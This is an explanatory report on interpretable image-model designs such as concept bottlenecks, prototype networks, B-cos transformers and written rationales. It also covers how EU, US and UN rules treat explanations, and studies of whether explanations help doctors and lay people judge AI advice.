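On ImageNet100 with a ResNet-50 encoder, a linear probe was right 91.30 per cent of the time and the nonlinear bottleneck 82.27 per cent, so the bottleneck made about twice as many errors. On Places365, a dataset of scenes in 365 categories, the figures were 47.33 and 33.64 per cent. Some designs recover accuracy by adding unnamed numbers alongside the concepts, but then part of the decision depends on numbers that a person can't interpret.

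Tapli and colleagues instead use distillation, also training the last layer to match the linear probe's class scores. This raised accuracy to 85.47 per cent on ImageNet100 and 35.44 per cent on Places365. The remaining gap depended on the encoder and on the model that supplied the concept scores.

| Encoder (accuracy on ImageNet100, per cent) | Linear probe | Concepts from CLIP | Concepts from SigLIP | Concepts from SAIL |
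|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30 | 89.16 | 90.12 | 85.56 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72 | 92.22 | 91.74 | 89.28 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56 | 95.84 | 96.14 | 93.56 |

With the best combinations, the bottleneck lowers accuracy by half a percentage point or less. For Perception Encoder, a recent large encoder, this means about 12 per cent more errors. A developer might well accept that in return for an explanation that users can correct.

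The user may not really get such an explanation. Distillation trains the bottleneck to reproduce everything the opaque probe does, including behaviour that depends on something other than the listed concepts. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to check the distilled models for leakage. Their experiment with random strings used SAIL, the source of concept scores with the lowest accuracy in the table. Interpreting the small gaps for CLIP and SigLIP would require the same experiment with those models. If random strings also gave close to 96 per cent accuracy with them, the high accuracy would be a sign of leakage.

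### Prototypes

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. In a typical design, the encoder produces a vector z_i for each patch, and the network learns a set of prototype vectors p_j, each belonging to a part of some training photograph. The class score is

s = Σ_j w_j × max_i sim(z_i, p_j),

where sim is a measure of similarity and w_j is the weight of prototype j for the class. The explanation for "cardinal" might show the bird's head next to the head of a cardinal from the training data, with a similarity of 0.9, a weight of 5 and therefore a contribution of 4.5. Nobody has to write a list of concepts or label them, because the network picks the prototypes during training.

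Early versions needed a lot of resources to train. According to Kazmierczak and colleagues, foundation models reduce the computation and labelling required. DINOv2 and Segment Anything help find the relevant regions of an image, which leads to more expressive prototypes, and CLIP lets developers represent a prototype by text as well as a picture. Developers have applied such networks to bird photographs and medical images. The survey does not compare their accuracy with that of opaque classifiers.

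There is also little evidence that prototype explanations are faithful. Each network learns its own prototypes, so no dataset can supply the correct ones for comparison. Most developers only show examples, though one of the three methods in the survey uses a deletion test.

Even if such a test goes well, a similarity of 0.9 between two heads does not show whether they match in colour, shape, texture or lighting. When the encoder is a vision transformer, the patch vectors may also contain information from other parts of the image, as DINOv2's "Elsewhere" concepts show. Two patches could then match because of something outside both of them, while the explanation shows them side by side as if their visible content were the reason. Developers could test for this by covering the rest of the image. If the similarity drops sharply while the head is still visible, the match depended on something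 outside the head.

### B-cos networks

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks make only the last steps readable. B-cos networks change every layer, so that the whole calculation for one image reduces to a single matrix:

y(x) = W(x) x.

In the equation y = W(x)x, x is the image as a list of pixel values, y contains the class scores, and the matrix W(x) is different for every image. Pixel value i contributes W(x)_ki × x_i to the score for class k, and these contributions add up exactly to that score. A network with ordinary ReLU layers and no constant terms can also be written in this form, but its matrix looks like noise to people.

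The B-cos layer addresses this by rewarding weights that resemble the input. For an input a and a weight vector ŵ of length one, its output is

cos(a, ŵ)^(B−1) × (ŵ · a).

With B = 2 and input a = (3, 4), the weight vector (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the input. An ordinary linear layer would output 3, but the B-cos layer outputs 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The weight vector (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input, so its cosine is 1 and the output is 5, the largest possible value. The two input values contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to that output. Because a large output requires a close match, training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images, and people can view the rows of W(x) as coloured pictures of those patterns.

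Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, adapted the design to transformers:

- Attention already has the right form, since it multiplies the tokens by a matrix of attention weights.
- B-cos layers replace the linear layers that compute the values, the output of each attention block, the MLPs and the class scores.
- In the MLPs, pairs of units of which only the larger counts replace the usual nonlinear function.
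- The network rescales its vectors only to compute the attention weights. Rescaling them elsewhere would hide how strongly earlier layers had responded.
- A learned pattern multiplies the attention weights to tell the network about positions. An ordinary ViT adds a position vector to each patch token, and a B-cos layer would then have to match content and position together.

The researchers trained ViTs in three sizes on ImageNet, on top of frozen features from a CNN. The B-cos versions were at least as accurate as ordinary ViTs in almost all configurations. The researchers advise caution because a ViT's accuracy depends heavily on training details, and they used one simple recipe for all models. They also did not test larger datasets, which benefit ViTs more than most networks.

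One test of the explanations combined four photographs of different classes into one image and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the right photograph. The built-in maps scored 2.47 times as high as attention rollout, the best post hoc method. Rollout gives the same map for every class, so it must average 25 per cent over the four photographs, which puts the built-in maps at roughly 62 per cent. In a second test, which removed up to a quarter of the pixels, the built-in maps did 1.99 times as well as rollout. Both tests ran all the methods on B-cos models. They show that a B-cos model's own map explains it better than the other methods tested, but not whether the model is easier to explain than an ordinary ViT.

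The decomposition is exact, but it treats W(x) as fixed even though W(x) changes with the image. The earlier example g(x) = 2.6x − 2x² can be written as (2.6 − 2x) × x, so at x = 1 its only pixel contributes 0.6, although making that pixel slightly darker raises the output. The attention weights in a B-cos transformer also depend on the image, and the map shows their effect but not why they have those values. Böhle and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security", because each map covers only one image and does not guarantee anything about others.

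Developers do not have to train a B-cos model from scratch. Wróbel and colleagues describe "B-cosification", which converts an existing model by fine-tuning it, with a fraction of the computation needed to train a new one. Kazmierczak and colleagues write that the conversion needs no retraining, but this is true only of retraining from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the maps explain the converted model, not the original. A hospital that wanted such explanations would have to switch to the converted model and repeat the validation.

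### Written reasons

Multimodal models can explain an answer in ordinary sentences. In rationale generation, a component writes a justification along with the answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before the answer.

Kazmierczak and colleagues note that the model behind a written rationale can remain completely opaque. The usual test compares the rationale with one that a person wrote for the same question, for example from the VQA-X dataset. A model can do well on this test by learning what people normally say about such pictures. Akhtar warns more generally that an external explanation module may reflect its own behaviour instead of the model's. For example, a classifier might recognise a cow by the grass while a separate language component writes "because it has horns and an udder". That rationale may be true of the cow and close to the human reference,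 but it doesn't explain how the classifier recognised the cow.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is more likely to be part of the computation, because the model receives its written steps as input before it answers. But the steps may have little effect on the answer. In the concept bottleneck, changing the crest score by 0.9 must change the cardinal score by 2.7, because the weight is 3, but no such rule connects a written step to the answer. Testing whether a step matters requires changing it, letting the model continue and checking whether the answer changes. Even a step that affects the answer may be an incomplete explanation. For example, a model that relied on a scanner's mark might write only about the shadow on the lung.

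In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the officer's cap contributed to the answer mainly through intermediate words, which is some evidence that such words can matter. But the researchers estimated these contributions from the model's internal vectors and did not test the effect of changing the words. They also measured which parts of the input the response depended on, not whether its sentences give the real reasons.

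Yuan and colleagues divide the credit between image and text by measuring how much a response's probability drops when the image is hidden. This drop is also a simple check of whether a text depends on the image at all. If the natural logarithm of the probability falls only from −10 to −11, the text is just 2.7 times as probable with the image, and the model could nearly have written it from the question alone. A fall from −10 to −40 would mean that the text depends strongly on the image, but a single word can cause such a fall while the other sentences just continue from that word.

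Models sometimes answer from general knowledge instead of the picture. Kazmierczak and colleagues cite research in which this led to wrong answers about diagrams. For example, given a food chain diagram with one arrow reversed, a model might answer as if the diagram were normal and write steps that correctly explain the normal version. Each step would sound reasonable to a reader who did not check the diagram.

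The statements about the image must also be true. Debole and colleagues asked LLaVA about each concept in each picture, and its answers are a rough test of this. On the bird photographs, 92 per cent of its positive answers were right, but it missed about a third of the features present. A written reason based on such answers would mostly mention real features but leave many out, possibly including the one that distinguishes two species.

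### Whether transparency has to cost accuracy

Akhtar writes that researchers widely presume that more explainable models perform worse, but that it is hard to find a study that rigorously establishes this. He sees this presumption as one reason researchers put more work into post hoc methods than into explainable designs. Tapli and colleagues, by contrast, describe the gap between concept bottlenecks and linear probes as a systematic trade-off. In their results, the gap ranges from 0.4 points to more than 13.

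According to Kazmierczak and colleagues, chain-of-thought methods, in which a model writes out its reasoning, have shown promise in maintaining or even improving accuracy. That is a good reason to use them, but it does not resolve the conflict between accuracy and explainability, because writing more text before answering can make a model more accurate even if the text does not describe how it reached the answer.

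A fair comparison would keep the encoder, data and training effort the same, and check that the explanations are faithful. The concept bottleneck experiments nearly meet the first condition, but the designs that lose the least accuracy have not passed a test with random words. The B-cos experiments nearly meet both conditions, though only on ImageNet and with models no larger than ViT-Base on top of a CNN. So there is fairly good evidence that a small model can produce its own explanations with little loss of accuracy, but no comparable evidence for an encoder with billions of weights.

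### Readable parts on an opaque encoder

A concept bottleneck model that uses 112 concepts to classify 200 bird species has 22,400 weights in its last layer. If its encoder has 86 million weights, the readable part is about 0.03 per cent of the model. Akhtar argues that a classifier with a carefully designed, meaningful last stage still needs an ordinary network underneath, which makes the whole model less explainable.

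Making the readable part more powerful can make it less readable. With ten thousand concepts, the last layer has two million weights, and each answer is a sum of ten thousand contributions. Developers therefore add a penalty during training that pushes most weights to zero. Akhtar describes a more radical approach, in which separate small models process the input features and the network only adds up their outputs. Such networks stay readable throughout, but they lack expressive power and scale poorly.

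B-cos networks avoid the division into a readable and an unreadable part, because W(x) includes every layer. But they represent each pixel by six colour values (red, green, blue and the complement of each), so each class has 301,056 weights for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and these weights change from image to image. The map can show that the pixels around the crest supported "cardinal", and the coloured weights can suggest what pattern the network matched there, but neither gives a rule for what counts as a crest in other photographs.

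Similarly, the birdwatcher who corrected the crest score knows that the extractor missed the crest, but not whether this was because the feathers lay flat, a branch was behind the head or the training data lacked such photographs, so she cannot predict when it will happen again. She could correct the score only because she could see the crest herself. A doctor can likewise correct the score for a concept such as "fluid in the lung" if the fluid is clearly visible on the scan, but not if the model gives a score for something she cannot see.

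## What law and regulators ask of image-reading systems in high-stakes use

A doctor who checks a model's concept scores and corrects one of them is doing what the EU's AI Act calls human oversight. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most duties on the provider, who develops a system and sells it or puts it into use, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on how a system is used rather than on its technology. The same encoder can be part of a high-risk system in a hospital and part of a photo album app that carries hardly any duties.

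### Which image systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk in two ways, the first of which is through its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets out in *High-risk AI systems*: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Uses that involve reading images include face recognition and monitoring exam candidates for cheating.

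The second route to high-risk status is through product law. Section A of Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. Section B covers other products, including road vehicles, and almost none of the Act applies directly to AI in them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties in July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

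| Systems or rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, medical devices and other Section A products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, explanation of individual decisions | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

Many systems will remain exempt after the deadline. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a scan-reading system before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old encoder in a product even when a better one is available. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

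The EU may also reduce the rules for medical devices. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it can then limit Articles 13 and 14 for those products. The European Commission (2025) has separately proposed changes to the medical device rules that would move these devices to Section B. If the EU adopts that part, Articles 13 and 14 would apply to them only through medical device law.

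### Article 13: what the provider tells the deployer

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the known circumstances that could affect accuracy or create risks.

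The requirement on explanations is weaker. The instructions must cover the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". This could mean whenever the output needs explaining, or only when the system has such a function. The second reading would reward opacity, because a developer would have to describe a heatmap only if they had included one.

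The general duty to make outputs interpretable has no such exception, but "interpret" could mean very little. A deployer who knows that 80 per cent of scans scored 0.8 turned out to show pneumonia can interpret the score without knowing anything about how the model produced it.

appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, links explainability techniques to several points of Article 13. They are one way to comply, and the Article doesn't name any of them or set a minimum quality. The closest it comes to faithfulness is the word "correct". Instructions that presented a heatmap as the model's reasons would arguably break the rule if the heatmap stayed the same after someone randomised the model's weights.

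### Article 14: human oversight

Article 14 concerns the people who supervise a system in use. Its purpose, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. According to the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, the provider must enable supervisors, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

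- understand the system's capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output,
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this.

They must also be able to disregard the output or stop the system.

Only the third point comes close to requiring an explanation of a single answer. *Trustworthy AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Zuluaga, Išgum and Bach Cuadra) treats oversight and explanation as separate layers. The oversight layer consists of automatic checks of image quality, estimates of the model's uncertainty, and a second system that looks for errors in the output. A radiologist could use these to decide when to ignore the model, without learning why it gave its answer.

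These checks can miss a shortcut, such as a mark from the scanner, because the image may be sharp and the model's confidence high. Zuluaga and colleagues write that gradient maps can expose such unintended cues, but an unfaithful map would lead the radiologist to misinterpret the output.

Article 14 also leaves it unclear who is responsible if supervisors still trust the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility between providers and deployers asymmetric because the provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the people who may be biased work for the deployer. The Omnibus has also relaxed the duty to train them. Organisations must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

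### Article 86: explanation of individual decisions

Articles 13 and 14 give nothing directly to the person in the picture. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer if all of these conditions hold:

1. The deployer made a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III.
2. The decision has legal effects or affects the person similarly strongly.
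3. The person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Suppose border police turn a traveller away because a face recognition system matched her with someone on a wanted list. They would have to tell her that the system proposed the match, whether an officer compared the two photographs, and what else they considered. They would probably not have to tell her which features of her face produced the match, because the Article requires an explanation of the decision, not the model. It is less clear that they could leave this out if the officer simply accepted the match, since the match is then the main element of the decision.

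Article 86 does not cover medical devices unless their use also appears in Annex III. It also excludes safety components in critical infrastructure, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists road traffic as an example.

Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), an Austrian consumer manual from before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the right in Article 86. That date still stands, because the Omnibus moved only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, the rule that makes Annex III uses high-risk is in Chapter III and does not apply until December 2027. Systems on the market before then are also exempt from the Act's high-risk regime until their design changes significantly. The right may therefore be in force for sixteen months with hardly any systems to apply it to. A court could decide otherwise, since Article 86 refers directly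 to the list in Annex III.

### Data protection law and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right is older than the AI Act and does not depend on the Act's dates. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means.

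A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated her as a bad risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her little except that it had weighted certain data about her equally. Its information even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value.

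The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so that they can contest the decision. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. For a vision transformer, this rules out both the weights and a full record of the calculation, even though both are faithful to what the model does.

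The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. This works well for a credit score, where the agency can say that a higher income would have led to approval. A photograph has no variable like income to change. A deployer could cover part of the image and report that the score fell from 0.8 to 0.3, but the fall may depend on whether it used grey or a blur.

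The phrase "actually applied" is the clearest requirement of faithfulness in any of these rules. A concept list would have the right form because it is short and readable. But if the concept scores leak, the list does not describe the principles the model actually applied.

A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, it may have to show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. This could matter for large models, because an authority can hire experts to run tests a private person can't.

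The GDPR right and Article 86 overlap only partly. The GDPR right covers decisions in any field, but only if they are solely automated, while Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person took part. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect beside the GDPR. That seems right for credit scores, but less so for medical images, which a person usually reviews.

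### Medical devices in the United States

Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises doctors from device regulation if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so such software generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) even if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations.

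Most manufacturers get FDA permission to sell a device by showing, largely through performance tests, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's statements on transparency go further but are not binding. In principles published in 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators asked manufacturers to communicate a device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended describing the model, its training data and its performance for different groups of patients.

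By mid-2025, the FDA's public list had more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them in radiology. At least one uses a foundation model. Early in 2025, Aidoc announced clearance for software that looks for rib fractures on CT scans and is built on the company's own foundation model, CARE1. It was hard to tell from the list how many devices used foundation models, because the FDA had not yet marked them and said only that it would explore ways to do so.

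The FDA's rule for software that moves urgent scans up a radiologist's list restricts explanations. By the rule's definition, software in this class does not mark or highlight any location in the original image, so a heatmap over the scan would put the product in a different class. The restriction makes some sense, since a highlighted spot is a diagnostic claim and needs its own evidence, but it means the radiologist learns only that the software flagged the scan as urgent.

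### Automated driving

Rules for automated cars require manufacturers to show that the car drives safely, but not to explain its decisions. UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The manufacturer must pass driving tests and an audit of its safety concept, and the car must record events such as when the system was switched on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. This record can show whether the driver or the system was driving at the time of a crash, but not why the network mistook a lorry for an empty road, for example.

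UN experts have since drafted a broader regulation based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as its benchmark. In the United States, the federal regulator requires companies to report certain crashes. The AI Act adds little for now because vehicles are in Section B, but the EU intends to add corresponding requirements to vehicle law later.

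This approach depends on describing the conditions in which the car may drive, such as motorways in daylight. Engineers can then search those conditions systematically for weak points. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) write in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* that nobody can describe a foundation model's possible inputs in this way, so developers compare such models on benchmarks instead. They conclude that testing has to take place at the level of the application. A carmaker that uses a general encoder can still define where the car drives, but the encoder's good results elsewhere won't prove much about the car.

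### What would satisfy each rule

The table compares the rules with the five properties of a good explanation. The entries are interpretations, since the European texts do not mention heatmaps or concept lists.

| Rule | Properties it implies | Heatmap | Concept list | Test report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Complexity; faithfulness through "correct" | Optional addition | Optional addition | Required, perhaps sufficient |
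| AI Act, Article 14 | Faithfulness, objectiveness | Useful if faithful | Useful if faithful | Covers limitations, not single answers |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Complexity, some faithfulness | Not alone | Partly | No |
| GDPR after C-203/22 | Faithfulness, complexity | Not without words | Yes, if faithful | No |
| FDA, scan triage | None | Not on the original scan | Not required | Yes |
| UN Regulation 157 | None | Not required | Not required | Yes, with an audit |

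None of the rules implies that an explanation must be robust or that an explanation method must work across models. The AI Act requires systems to be robust, but that requirement applies to their answers, not their explanations.

None of them sets a technical standard for faithfulness either. In the EU, one could come from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI is drafting standards for the Act, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and providers who follow an officially recognised standard are presumed to comply. Articles 13 and 14 don't require the committee to include a test of explanations. If it did include one, such as deletion, the choice would matter a lot, because different tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

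### A hospital that adapts an encoder for chest X-rays

Suppose a European hospital downloads a general encoder and trains a linear probe on its own chest X-rays to detect collapsed lungs. The software moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologists' list. The hospital developed the system and uses it, so it is both provider and deployer.

The rules for a medical image-reading system depend on what it does and who builds it. Software that supports diagnosis usually needs an outside assessment under EU medical device law, which would make it high-risk under the EU AI Act from August 2028. Hospitals that build devices only for their own patients can sometimes avoid that assessment, and it is then doubtful whether the system counts as high-risk by this route. But Annex III of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".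 Software that decides the order in which emergency patients are seen may fall under this entry, with duties from December 2027 and a right to explanation under Article 86. Software that only sorts routine scans probably falls outside it.

The European Commission also makes fine distinctions in its examples for another entry in Annex III. A system that invites people to mammograms is high-risk if it evaluates whether they are eligible, but can fall outside that entry if it only identifies who needs preventive care.

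The hospital must give its radiologists instructions and the means to supervise the system. Suppose it tests the software on 1,000 scans, of which 20 show a collapsed lung, and the software flags 60 scans, including 18 of the 20. A collapsed lung then appears in 30 per cent of flagged scans and about 0.2 per cent of unflagged ones, which helps a radiologist interpret a flag. The hospital should also report these rates separately for different scanners and patient groups, and for scans with and without a chest drain, because doctors insert drains to treat collapsed lungs and the probe may have learned to recognise the drain. It could add a heatmap, but it would have to test whether the heatmap accurately shows what this probe relies on.

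Suppose the software fails to flag a man's scan and he waits six hours for treatment. If Article 86 applies, the hospital must explain what role the software played and what else determined his place in the queue. It can do that without knowing much about the encoder. He could ask for more under the GDPR, but he would have to show that the decision was solely automated. The diagnosis isn't, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan, but the order of the queue may be, and in an emergency that order could affect him seriously.

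Issuing the order without human review would create a bigger problem for the hospital than having to explain it. The GDPR allows solely automated decisions based on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under the law. The hospital would do better to have a nurse or doctor review the order, which would also weaken the man's claim to an explanation.

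To answer him fully, the hospital would need to know why the encoder gave his scan an embedding that the probe scored as harmless. The amended AI Act gives it some claim on suppliers. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing to provide the information and technical access that the system's provider needs to comply, and authorities can fine it for failing to do so. However, the yardstick is the generally acknowledged state of the art, and several things are beyond that or beyond the supplier's knowledge:

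- **The meaning of the embedding.** The supplier does not know what its 768 numbers stand for either.
- **Failure modes on chest X-rays.** A supplier that built the encoder for general use may never have tested it on them.
- **The responsible training images.** Even a supplier willing to disclose its data could not trace one answer back to them.

Mock and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for foundation models than for simpler bought-in components, such as software that reads printed text. They also doubt that suppliers with strong market positions will prove their models trustworthy unless regulators or customers press them to.

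A hospital that builds on CLIP probably has no right to any further information from OpenAI, which released the model's weights under an open-source licence. A supplier's duty to cooperate does not cover free and open-source components, except for "general-purpose AI models". The Commission's 2025 guidelines use that term mainly for models that generate text, images or video, and an encoder such as CLIP's produces only vectors.

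## Whether explanations help people decide, and whether opaque models should be used

The EU's rules on human oversight rely on people to notice when a model is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do this with image models, and whether explanations help. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong) from under-reliance (overriding it when it is right). If an explanation only makes people follow the AI more often, under-reliance falls and over-reliance rises. If the AI is usually right, people's average accuracy then improves even when the explanation did not help them judge the answer.

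### Lay people and family doctors judging skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In one, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. They answered once with help from a vision transformer and once without. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of help, and the table shows how each kind changed accuracy, in percentage points.

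| Kind of help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Gains and losses grow together, as one would expect if the explanations only changed how often people gave in to the AI. Suppose people adopt its answer with probability f, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise keep their own. If a is their unaided accuracy on the images the AI gets right, and b their unaided accuracy on those it gets wrong, then

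gain = f(1 − a), loss = f·b, and gain/loss = (1 − a)/b.

This ratio does not depend on f, but an explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad would raise it. The ratio was 0.59 for the answer alone, 0.62 for heatmaps, 0.64 for similar images, and 0.64 for written reasons. With only two wrong predictions per person, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

If people reacted the same way to other models, they would be more accurate on average with written reasons than with the bare answer whenever the model was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. A developer who measured only average accuracy would therefore choose written reasons, the format that most misleads people when the model is wrong.

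The written reasons were the most persuasive explanations in the experiment, but they had the weakest connection to the model they were meant to explain. They came from GPT-4V, a multimodal chat model, which had to justify a different network's answer. GPT-4V could describe the mole, but not how that network had reached its answer. When the network mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half did not match the other, which sounds like a reason a doctor would give.

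In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, with help from a CNN that was right about 79 per cent of the time. Unaided, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5 per cent of cases, and the CNN raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the physicians' unaided accuracy was already too low to fall much.

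The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the role of expertise, because the students relied on the AI more. It also has a weakness, because the researchers call participants deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, even those who rejected the AI's answer and chose another wrong one.

Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports for MIT News that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, the prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.1 points more than written explanations did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations (correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). For lay people, written explanations made this match worse when the AI was wrong.

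Among doctors given written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher for those who saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Each combination of format and order had only about 19 doctors, so the difference is about four people. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

### Radiologists reading a model's reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for written explanations. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from CT or MRI scans and a short description of the patient. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with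 step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors. Their figures on reliance support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. When both diagnosis and explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4 in 30.4 per cent of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the plain diagnosis. With the list, they followed the first entry in 80 per cent of cases.

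Part of the gain came from better answers. GPT-4 was right about 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned in steps and about 15 when it did not, and one more right answer in 20 could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to five percentage points. In a statistical model that corrected for this, the reasoning was still associated with higher accuracy. But it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. They argue that this analysis leaves out the cases where support made the most difference.

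The written descriptions may have made the reasoning easier to check than an image alone would have. In the published example, the description already lists the masses in the patient's eye socket and liver. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists, so the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had followed it every time.

### Dermatologists and pathologists

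Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists while they diagnosed 16 skin images each. The dermatologists first saw only the AI's prediction. Later they saw the same images with an explanation that named a visual characteristic doctors use and marked its location. Their accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent, a gain of less than half an image per person. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse. The phase with explanations always came second, so familiarity with the images or the task may have contributed to the gain.

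The dermatologists made about three more eye fixations per image when they were given explanations. Each fixation lasts roughly 0.3 seconds, so this adds less than a second of looking. They looked longer when they disagreed with the AI, with or without an explanation.

The explanations may not have given the AI's real reasons. An earlier version of the classifier had learned only from images in which dermatologists had marked the characteristics. To improve its accuracy, Chanda and colleagues added a separate output for the diagnosis and trained it on unmarked images as well. The diagnosis and the characteristics share a network, but the diagnosis is not computed from the characteristics, as it would be in a concept bottleneck.

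Doctors also over-rely on AI that gives no explanation. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. One measure of such influence is the weight of advice,

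ω = (F − I) / (A − I),

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who moves from 40 to 50 per cent after the AI suggests 60 has ω = 0.5. In a related statistical model, the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

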